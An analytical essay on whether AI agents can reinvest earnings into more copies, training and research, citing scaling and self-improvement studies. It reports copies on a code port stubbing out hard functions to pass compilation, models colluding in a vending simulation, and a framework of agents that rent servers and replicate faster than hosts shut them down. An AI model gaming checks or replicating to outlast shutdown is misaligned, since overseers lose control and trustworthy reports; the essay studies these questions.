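Copies can also attempt the same problem separately, which takes no coordination. If each try has a 5% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of N tries succeeds is 1 − 0.95^N. Ten tries give 40% and fifty give 92%. Returns still diminish, from five percentage points for the first try to 0.4 for the fiftieth.

Tries by copies of the same model may be far from independent. A 5% success rate could mean that the model always solves the same 5% of problems and never solves the rest, in which case fifty tries solve no more than one. Or each try might succeed half the time on 10% of problems and never on the rest. Ten tries would then solve about 10% of the problems, and fifty would solve almost no more.

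Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) also found that models' wrong answers were systematically related.

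In the newer study, models from the same company tended to share more of their errors, though neither study compared copies of one model. Two versions of Meta's Llama, one apparently built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying calls to several companies' models may therefore help less than one would hope.

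Someone also has to recognise the right answer. A mathematical proof or a program with a complete set of tests is easy to check automatically, so fifty tries at one can be worth paying for. Business plans are harder to check, and an agent with fifty of them may not be able to tell which is best. A vote among the copies fails when most of them make the same mistake, and a judge built on a similar model can miss that mistake too. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

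### What an extra dollar buys

An agent with money to reinvest doesn't have to split a fixed budget. It could buy either of the two setups that Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*: a single agent, or an agent that could start up to 20 helpers. Each setup had to build whole programs from descriptions. The study used 30 randomly chosen tasks from each of two benchmarks, and the agents couldn't see the tests that scored their programs.

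When agents had helpers, their programs passed about 1 to 5 percentage points more of the tests but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much to build. Single agents could have built roughly three programs for the price of one built with helpers. If customers pay for each working program, an agent should put each new copy on a separate job for as long as it can find more jobs.

Helpers added more on hard tasks, but mostly by making up for a weakness that could be fixed without paying for helpers. On one hard task, rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped when its program passed only 47% of the hidden tests. With helpers, it reached 77%. When Lyu and colleagues told the single agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing its own, it reached 75% at a fraction of the cost. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% without help, and helpers added two points. Some of what extra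 copies add today may therefore disappear as models get better at checking their own work.

Copies also start fresh, a benefit that may last longer. As the record of its work grows, an agent can get stuck making small edits to the same code. Lyu and colleagues let agents work on three hard tasks for up to 20 hours of agent time, and handing the code to a series of fresh sessions produced faster early progress every time. *SquidAgent* treats starting over as a cost, but here it was an advantage. An agent can get the same advantage by restarting itself, without running twenty copies at once.

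In these long runs, teams sometimes finished ahead of a single agent that had spent the same amount. The clearest case was a program for comparing files, where the single agent had put nearly all its code in one file and the team had divided it into modules. When the single agent wrote modules by itself, the difference was small or the single agent finished ahead. Long team runs cost about $500 each with GPT-5.6 Sol, while runs that ended when the agent decided it was finished cost under $20.

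*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) found much better returns. Its system detects conflicts as soon as an agent tries to save a change. When the researchers raised the maximum number of coding agents from 2 to 8 on a set of 16 programming projects, the total cost rose from $199 to $429. Each percentage point of the score still cost $5 to $6, so the score must have roughly doubled. The work still took about 13 hours.

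The difference may depend on whether agents can check their work. Lyu and colleagues point out that the benchmark family behind that result lets agents run the tests that score them, so every copy can tell whether its part works. Their own benchmarks hide the tests. Simple projects also never got more than two agents, which kept the system from running idle copies. Constant returns up to eight agents are weak evidence that returns would stay constant with eighty.

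### Teams of 16 and 64

Larger teams have built things that would have taken a single agent far longer. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies worked without active human intervention to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost $20,000, or about $10 a session. The resulting 100,000-line compiler could compile the Linux kernel. Chris Lattner, who built a widely used compiler, reviewed it for Modular and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team.

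Sumner's project was larger and more closely supervised. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig code, and he wanted to translate it into Rust, which prevents many kinds of memory error. He first spent three hours with Claude writing a translation guide for every copy to read. The guide was a manual way to do a small part of what Patel expects merging to do.

When Sumner started the copies on all 1,448 files, they began undoing each other's work within about two minutes. He forbade the commands responsible and divided the copies among four separate working folders. Later, 64 copies worked through 16,000 compiler errors, split into small jobs. They worked in groups of four: one copy fixed an error, two looked for faults in the fix, and one applied the corrections. Because half of the copies were reviewers, doubling the team with the same grouping would have added only 32 writers.

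The reviewers were necessary partly because the copies still had a principal-agent problem despite sharing goals. Some copies, when told to get the code to compile, replaced the difficult functions with empty placeholders. Sumner had reviewers reject code that needed a long comment to justify it, and the behaviour stopped within hours. He also found that a copy was biased towards getting its own code accepted. Reviewers saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and they caught serious memory errors that the author had missed. Copies of one model may be less likely to make the same mistakes when they have read different things.

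Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks that worked in either language. After eleven days, every check passed on all six kinds of computer, and Sumner adopted the new version. Nineteen known errors still got through, and the team has since fixed them. Most came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. An author and two reviewers can easily share this kind of mistake when all three are the same model.

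Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but there is outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version number of Bun in his own installation of Claude Code, which fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code has shipped with the Rust version since June.

The Bun port is strong evidence that money can buy useful work from 64 copies on one job, if the job splits into small pieces and a large test suite already exists. It is weaker evidence about how much the sixty-fourth copy added, because nobody repeated the port with 32 copies or 128. More copies might not have helped much, since all of them shared one machine with a slow disk, and a single badly chosen search could delay them all for minutes.

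## How does money become a more capable system?

A 65th copy of Claude on the Bun port would have been no more capable than the other 64. An agent with enough copies can instead spend its money on a more capable system, by paying for longer thinking on each problem, training that produces new weights, or research into more efficient methods.

### Longer thinking

When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of the model's scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The score rose from around 20% to around 80% as inference compute increased about 100-fold. The scores formed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each tenfold increase in compute added about 30 percentage points.

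A straight line on such a graph means every further point costs more than the last. Suppose, with invented prices, that o1 scores 20% at 1 cent per problem, 50% at 10 cents and 80% at $1, and that each right answer earns $1. Going from 20% to 50% adds 30 cents of expected revenue per problem and costs 9 cents. Going from 50% to 80% adds the same revenue but costs 90 cents, so an agent should pay for it only if a right answer earns at least $3.

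OpenAI's other graph covered reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many problems and a program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Using 100 times as much compute for this training raised the score from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half the gain from using 100 times as much for inference. The philosopher Toby Ord inferred that matching that gain from inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

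Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarizes Ord's wider argument and replies to it. Ord thinks reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to make good use of longer outputs, so getting the gains means paying for those outputs too. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but a long chain of reasoning has to be paid for on each job. Ord therefore expects extra compute to drive progress much less than it has so far.

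Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, agrees that longer thinking is often the better purchase when a model can already solve a problem that way. But it disputes in its reply that the cost will stay high, because the price of reaching a fixed level of capability has been falling very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, a model called o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 for the first model able to do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

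The price falls because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, write software that runs models more efficiently, and teach models to reason more concisely. Chips also get cheaper for the same amount of computation. Epoch AI cautions that the small models trained this way tend to be brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the price may be falling more slowly than benchmark results suggest. A model below a certain size probably can't be a good general agent, however well its developer trains it.

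Ord and Epoch AI are mostly describing different purchases. Ord's costs apply to an agent that wants the best results available today, while the falling price Epoch AI describes helps an agent that can use what was best a year or two ago. The agent gets that lower price by waiting, whether or not it invests, and so do its competitors. If it pays $50,000 for a job that will cost $5,000 next year, it needs a customer who will pay much more to have the work now.

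### What ten times the training buys

A language model's developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the loss falls as a power law, which can be written with an exponent of about 0.05:

loss = constant × compute^(−0.05)

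Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. A later law called Chinchilla, published in 2022, relates loss to both data and compute. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as still the basic model for pretraining.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide to what a model can do for a customer than an 11% lower loss. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each tenfold increase in training compute is associated with a gain of about 15 points on the index. That is nearly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic will have achieved that improvement partly with better methods. The relation between compute and capability has stayed close to a straight line over many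 tenfold increases, although there is little public data on the compute behind models released since 2024.

Developers have kept moving along this line by spending more. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, so each tenfold increase has taken about a year and a half. Each of these increases adds a similar number of points but needs ten times as much compute as the one before.

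Much less is known about reinforcement learning, since companies have published few of their results. Epoch AI doubts Ord's figure of 10,000 because he had to read it off a graph with few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. Better methods can also increase the gain from added compute. In one comparison, a newer method gained more than twice as much as an older one from each tenfold increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than o1's training. In o1's early days, reinforcement learning was still a small part of the cost of training, so OpenAI had little reason to make it efficient.

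The agent also has to pay for training in one large purchase. In an invented example, a leading model needs 30,000 chips for 90 days at $3 per chip-hour, so the run costs about $194 million. An agent with $1 million could afford a run about 200 times smaller, but at 15 points per tenfold increase, the resulting model would score about 34 points lower. That is twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The agent could instead rent a far better model by the hour. If it trains a successor at all, it will usually do better to start from published weights and train them further for its own line of work.

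The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other training that never reached a public product. A newcomer who could afford the final run would still need to know what to train and how.

### Train once, deploy many

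If ten copies share the hypothetical $194 million training bill, each has to earn back about $19 million, but with 100,000 copies that falls to less than $2,000. In an essay, Epoch AI argues that this "train-once-deploy-many" property gives AI increasing returns to scale, so doubling the compute more than doubles the output.

The argument starts with two assumptions. The first is that twice as many copies do twice as much work. The second is that developers can trade training against inference. They can train a small model for longer than usual so that it is cheap to run, for example, or save on training and let the model make many attempts at each problem. Together these give a formula:

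output = constant × inference compute × (training compute)^c

The exponent c measures how much inference compute a developer can save by training more. Epoch AI estimates that it is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, doubling training compute doubles the output a company gets from the same inference compute. Doubling inference compute also doubles output, so a company that doubles both gets four times the output for twice the compute.

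This can be consistent with the power law, in which ten times the compute cuts the loss by only 11%, because loss measures errors in prediction and the formula measures finished work. A model with slightly lower loss makes fewer of the early mistakes that ruin a long job, so it may need far fewer attempts to finish one.

The trade-off usually holds over a few orders of magnitude (tenfold steps). Past that point, more training saves less and less inference. Epoch AI shows that increasing returns don't require an unlimited trade-off, because a company that grows its training and inference together can keep their ratio within the range where the trade-off holds. Returns still can't keep increasing forever, because each product needs some minimum computation and more training eventually stops improving the model at a given task. Epoch AI concludes that returns increase for some number of doublings,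 but doesn't estimate how many.

The assumption about copies is also too generous when they have to share work, since some teams do worse than a single agent. Epoch AI assumes stable prices too, but if a company has to cut its price by more than half to sell four times the output, its revenue less than doubles.

Epoch AI also models an extreme case in which AI systems make the chips themselves and reinvest all their output in more chips. With c = 1, the growth rate doubles each time the stock of chips doubles, so growth keeps accelerating. The model assumes that chips don't wear out and that making them needs no other inputs, so it shows how increasing returns behave when nothing limits them.

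### Yudkowsky's question

Spending on training or longer thinking can make a system more capable using existing methods. Research can improve those methods, so that each later dollar spent on compute adds more capability. If AI systems do the research, the improved systems may do the next round of research even better.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the gain from this process the return on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the pile can split an atom, which releases more neutrons. The reaction grows if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron, and dies out if it leads to fewer. Yudkowsky asked whether a unit of thinking, invested in better thinking, returns more or less than one unit.

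He described three answers without assigning them probabilities. If the return is below one, AI research fizzles out. On this view, most interesting problems need exponentially more computing power for each steady gain, and millions of copies of a brilliant scientist would achieve only a little more than one copy would. The graph of o1's scores and the scaling laws both roughly fit this pattern, although steady gains in test scores may still be worth exponentially increasing amounts of money. If the return is slightly above one, AI adds gradually to a world economy that already reinvests in science, and no single system matters much compared with billions of people.

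The case for a return well above one depends on a difference in what humans and AI systems can buy with their wealth. Agriculture, science and computers made people richer, but nobody could spend the proceeds on a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI system can spend its gains on the equivalent of both, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be much steeper than anything in human history. An AI system does have this extra way to invest, but the contrast with humans doesn't show how much the investment earns.

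Two loops with the same return can grow at very different speeds, depending on how long each return takes to arrive. In Fermi's pile, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons had all come out immediately, the same 1.0006 would have doubled the reaction every tenth of a second. An AI system that improves its own software may see the benefit within days, but one that needs a new chip factory will wait years.

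### When research speeds itself up

Yudkowsky had no data to answer his question, so he proposed that each side write down its return curve so that later evidence could rule some out. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the elasticities they use to measure the strength of a loop. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which triples if new methods reach the same capability with a third of the training compute. One measure of it, based on the time it takes to train a model as good as GPT-2, rose about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

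Two feedback loops affect how fast algorithms improve. Past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which can then help with the research. Acceleration can sustain itself only if the two loops have a combined strength above 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the first loop alone has been well below 1, and steady progress has needed more and more researchers, so the loop through AI would have to make up the difference.

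AI may speed up progress only for a while, because it can speed up some parts of the work and leave others unchanged. Suppose a training run uses 50 units of compute on each of two processes, and AI researchers make one of them 100 times as efficient. The run now needs 50.5 units instead of 100, and further improvements to that process could save at most another half unit. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived gain a growth spurt. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

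Research gains may also depend on how much compute the developer already has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) estimated that pretraining methods improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale and 1.5 times at small scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which describes the same research, reports that new algorithms from 2012 to 2023 saved proportionally more compute on larger models. An agent renting one machine would therefore gain less from the same discovery than a company with 100,000 chips. Some discoveries might hardly help if developers stopped adding compute.

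Even a lasting acceleration might not earn money. An AI system could become extremely good at optimising training code, where it can easily check whether a change worked, but improve much less at the broader work that customers pay for.

### The apples within reach

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives some idea of how much AI agents can contribute to research. Contestants try to set a record for the fastest time to train a small language model to a fixed quality on eight chips. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI agents, classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The official history credited four records to AI agents working with people, and METR rated none of the four ideas as deep. But recent records by people were similar, and four is a very small sample. One of the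 agents found that a setting in the program had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months.

In a later study, METR (2026) ran six agents itself, starting from the 78th record. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and chip time. To compare them with people, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. A 1% speedup seemed to take a person about 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. This cost stayed surprisingly steady as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half.

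METR then worked out each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which it achieves as much as a person would with the same money. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of zero, because their apparent gains were random variation in the timings. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. METR estimates that all the human work on the contest was worth about $250,000.

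Running an agent twice doesn't bring twice the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget. METR explains this with a model of apple-picking, in which an agent can pick only the apples within its reach and a second run searches the same low branches. The newer agents kept improving up to several thousand dollars, but they gained roughly the same amount from each doubling of the budget, so each extra dollar added less. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 versions of the program, mostly with different combinations of settings. The contest's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", and would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which was the kind of improvement people often contribute.

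The dollar figures are rough. If a 1% speedup really costs a person $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' spending, probably because METR gave them constant access to 32 chips. By contrast, the two contestants had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. METR thinks cheaper experiments would have saved money without making the best results much better.

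The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test left out newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. This matters because models differ in how much they can find. GPT-5 found nothing, while GPT-5.5 found several real improvements. The contest shows that a given model soon runs out of improvements it can find. For the research loop to continue, each model has to find enough to help build a successor that can find more.

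### Is the loop strong enough yet?

To estimate whether AI research is already accelerating by itself, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange their condition into a product of three numbers:

return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the return is 1. The 6.5 comes from the same relation as the 15 points per tenfold increase, assuming that a better algorithm helps as much as a proportional amount of extra compute. The remaining number has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which gives their 15% threshold.

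Their 9% estimate starts with a survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when studies found no clear benefit to engineers. A 9% productivity gain per point, compounded over 16 points, gives roughly that fourfold increase. The loop's strength is then 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling would mean only about 4% per point. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk from AI research.

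The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of AI development, that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year. Using tenfold instead of threefold in the formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in algorithmic efficiency, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher. Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop is still too weak is a reasonable best guess, but one plausible change to the inputs would reverse it.

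The calculation leaves out the loops through money, which would add to this. With the research loop at 0.6, they would have to supply another 0.4 to bring the total to 1, and nobody has measured them well enough to say whether they do. AI companies get most of their budgets from investors, so for now the loop through money depends on how much investors, as well as customers, will pay for each improvement.

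Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. Anthropic published some evidence of this kind in September 2026. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, the company rates its research work from 0, where AI has no part in it, to 5, where AI works with no human involved. At level 4 Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where Claude at least does large chunks of a task under close direction, and none was at level 5.

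Claude also did the rating. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the levels. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the 26% is too high, but the same bias would probably have raised the February figure too, so it is less likely to explain the steep rise.

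Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the figures the clearest sign yet that AI can speed up the development of future models. But they measure how much of the work Claude leads, and the effect on speed can be much smaller. By Amdahl's law again, if that 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports such a limit at Anthropic, where Claude now produces so much code that the people reviewing it have become the bottleneck. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

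## When does the loop pay for itself, and has any AI agent managed it?

An agent gets more copies or a better model only if somebody pays for them. For the loop to run on the agent's own earnings, the agent must at least meet Qu and colleagues' break-even condition, which requires expected revenue over some period to cover all running costs, including the cost of failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition can keep running after its sponsor loses interest.

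Whether an agent pays for itself can depend on the period measured. Suppose an agent costs $400 a month to run, earns $1,000 in March and earns nothing in April. It makes a $200 profit over the two months, but it can't cover April's costs unless it saved $400 of March's income.

An agent's costs may exceed what it can earn without a human sponsor, and Qu and colleagues accept that this helps explain why no fully self-funding agents exist yet. But they argue that an agent doesn't have to be profitable at everything or all the time, and that one narrow line of work could be enough. An agent may also cope with irregular income better than a person, who has to eat even when unemployed. In a bad month, the agent can stop all its instances and pay for little more than file storage.

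### Four levels of independence

Qu and colleagues sort agents into four levels. At level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts, compute and payment methods, and can end the agent by stopping the program or cancelling its passwords. At level 2, the agent controls its own funds, such as in a cryptocurrency wallet, and breaks even. It still runs in one place, so the company that hosts it can shut it down however much money it has.

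At level 3, the agent can rent a new server, send its keys, memory and instructions there, and start another instance without human help. Closing one server then ends only the instance running on it. The family of instances persists if it starts new ones faster than people shut them down, which takes money as well as software. If the family has $700 left over each week and a replacement costs $50 to set up, it can replace 14 instances a week. If hosts close 20 a week, the family shrinks, even though every instance covers its own running costs.

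At level 4, the agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code as conditions change. It tests each change and reverses the ones that make things worse.

An agent can have the abilities of a high level without earning the income level 2 requires. Software can use donated money to rent a server and copy itself, so replication alone isn't evidence that an agent breaks even.

The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* makes the opposite inference, from income to replication. It argues that agents that earn more than they spend will survive, replicate, evolve and spread into every economic niche. The essay offers its scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. But the argument holds only if each new copy earns more than it costs, which the first copy's profit doesn't guarantee.

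Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for who gets the money when an agent replicates: each copy keeps its own wallet, all the copies share a wallet that the developer set up, or each copy passes part of its surplus to the developer once its balance is high enough. They expect the arrangements that benefit the developer to appear early. Agents can't spend on compute what the developer takes out, so those agents would grow more slowly.

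### When copying stops paying

A small model shows how a profitable agent can run out of reasons to copy itself. All its numbers are invented. N copies together earn 10·N^0.8 dollars an hour, and each copy costs $2 an hour to run:

profit per hour = 10·N^0.8 − 2N

The exponent of 0.8 stands for everything that makes a later copy add less revenue than an earlier one, such as duplicated work or a shortage of well-paid jobs.

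| Copies | Revenue per hour | Cost per hour | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $2 | $8 |
| 10 | $63 | $20 | $43 |
| 100 | $398 | $200 | $198 |
| 1,024 | $2,560 | $2,048 | $512 |
| 2,000 | $4,373 | $4,000 | $373 |
| 3,125 | $6,250 | $6,250 | $0 |

When an agent has N copies, one more adds about 8/N^0.2 dollars an hour in revenue. This falls to $2, the hourly cost of a copy, when N^0.2 = 4, or N = 1,024. Each copy after that loses money, although the agent as a whole stays profitable until it reaches 3,125 copies, where it breaks even. An agent that kept copying itself to that point would have about three times the most profitable number of copies and nothing left to reinvest.

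The manager in the earlier example from Lucas's model also did best with 1,024 employees, because that example used the same exponent and the same ratio of revenue to cost. She couldn't buy more talent, but the agent can buy something similar with a training run. Suppose a run raises earnings per copy by 20%, changing the 10 in the formula to 12. The best number of copies rises to about 2,550, and profit rises from $512 to about $1,274 an hour. If the run costs $1 million, the extra $762 an hour repays it in about 55 days.

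A single copy would gain only $2 an hour from the same training run, so it would need 57 years to repay the cost. The price of a fixed level of capability has been falling so fast that the improvement would be worthless by then. In this model, an agent with one copy should buy more copies, and an agent with 1,024 should pay for training.

Profit grows so much because better copies also make it worthwhile to run more of them. If the agent stayed at 1,024 copies, the training run would take about 81 days to repay. With an exponent of 0.8, profit at the best number of copies rises with the fifth power of earnings per copy, and 1.2^5 is about 2.5. A second 20% improvement would multiply profit by 2.5 again, so it could cost $2.5 million and still repay in 55 days. If each improvement cost ten times as much as the one before, the second would take about 220 days to repay and the third nearly two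 and a half years, so at some point the agent would do better to keep its money.

These results depend heavily on the exponent. The best number of copies is about 65 at an exponent of 0.7 and about 34 million at 0.9. At exactly 1, each copy makes $8 an hour in profit, and adding more copies is always profitable. The figure of 1,024 should not be read as a forecast, because a small error in the guessed exponent can change the predicted size from a modest business to one larger than any labour market.

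The model also leaves out the delay before clients pay. If they pay 30 days after the work, each copy has to run for 720 hours before its first payment arrives, which costs $1,440. An agent that starts with $600 would run out after 12.5 days, even though its business is profitable.

The model also assumes that the first copy earns five times what it costs. Each copy cost roughly $10 an hour on the Bun port, and at that rate even the first copy would make no profit. The exponent matters only once one copy can find work that pays more than its running costs.

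### What a freelance agent could earn

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover fields including architecture, video animation, product design and data analysis. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compared its work with the professional's, counting it as a success if a reasonable client would have accepted it. Manus, the best agent when the benchmark came out, had the 2.5% success rate mentioned earlier.

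By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had raised the best score to 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some early reports gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1%. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls had interrupted its evaluation after 218 projects, and it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the other 22.

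Combining these scores with the projects' prices gives a rough test of the break-even condition. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, lists an average project value of $632.60. If the projects an agent completes are worth that much on average, Fable 5 would earn 0.158 × $632.60, or about $100, per attempt. The table below compares each agent's expected revenue per attempt with the organisers' cap on its spending per project.

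| Agent | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending cap per attempt | Revenue per dollar if it spends the full cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus (2025) | 2.5% | $16 | $30 | $0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 | $0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 | $1.05 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 | $0.67 |

The last column probably understates the newer agents' profitability, because the Center for AI Safety chose its caps so that most projects would finish without reaching them. Fable 5 would break even if it spent less than $100 on an average attempt. Still, the best success rate rose more than sixfold, but the return on a fully spent budget rose only from 53 to 67 cents per dollar. Opus 4.8 completed about half as many projects as Fable 5 but would have had a better return if both had spent their full budgets, so the most capable model isn't necessarily the first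 to pay for itself.

These revenue figures could easily be too high. Half of the projects were worth $200 or less, and a few expensive ones, some above $10,000, raise the average. If Fable 5's successes were worth $200 each, it would earn $32 per attempt. It may earn more than that, because the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that had taken professionals longer, and longer projects presumably tend to pay more.

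A real freelancer also has to win the job and talk to the client, and the benchmark excludes projects that need such conversations. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that progress on three benchmarks of this kind should go along with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job.

Failure also reduces later income, because a freelancer whose clients reject five out of six projects will soon have no clients. An agent could protect its reputation by submitting only its good work, if it could tell which work was good. The Center for AI Safety tested something close to this by building an AI judge and adjusting it to match human verdicts on older models' work. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. If an agent relied on this judge, clients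 would reject about two thirds of what it submitted, even if the judge never turned down good work.

In one case GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom and deliver realistic pictures of the result. It made a good-looking picture with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and had no surface detail. Anyone who opened the model in the right software would have noticed, but AI judges are still bad at operating such software. A real client would probably have noticed and refused to pay.

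An agent has the advantage of being able to choose its jobs. Successes in the early tests clustered in audio work, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, so an agent that bid only on such jobs might do much better than its overall score. This fits Qu and colleagues' point about narrow lines of work.

Because clients accept or reject a whole project, revenue can also lag behind capability and then rise suddenly. Fable 5's design for an engagement ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but its prongs still looked unprofessional, so it would have earned nothing under the benchmark's standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested newer models on tasks from the writers' own research institute, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. That is impressive, but few clients would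 pay even a proportional share of the price for a partly finished floor plan. If the next models fix the last few faults in many projects at once, income could grow much faster than these scores.

### Running a shop

Unlike a freelancer working for a client, a shop owner has to decide for herself what needs doing. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes Andon Labs' test of this ability, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers (some of them dishonest) and handles late deliveries and refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000.

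Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (August 2026) reported on a version in which three models ran competing machines on the same San Francisco street. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. This end-of-year balance includes any money the agent started with, so it overstates what the agent earned. It is less than a fifth of the human estimate, but that estimate is for a machine without these rivals. The models could also email each other under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it, and undercutting like this can leave every seller poorer.

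Andon Labs and Anthropic have also let an AI agent run a real shop, in an experiment called Project Vend. According to IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026), the agent could find suppliers, answer customers, set prices and manage stock, but it lost money in the first phase through accumulated mistakes and discounts that customers could exploit. It did better in the second phase, after the organisers introduced a newer model, revised instructions, more tools and new roles. They made these changes together, so it isn't clear which helped. People diagnosed the problems and redesigned the business, whereas a level 4 agent would have to do that work itself and pay for it.

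### Claims of agents that fund themselves

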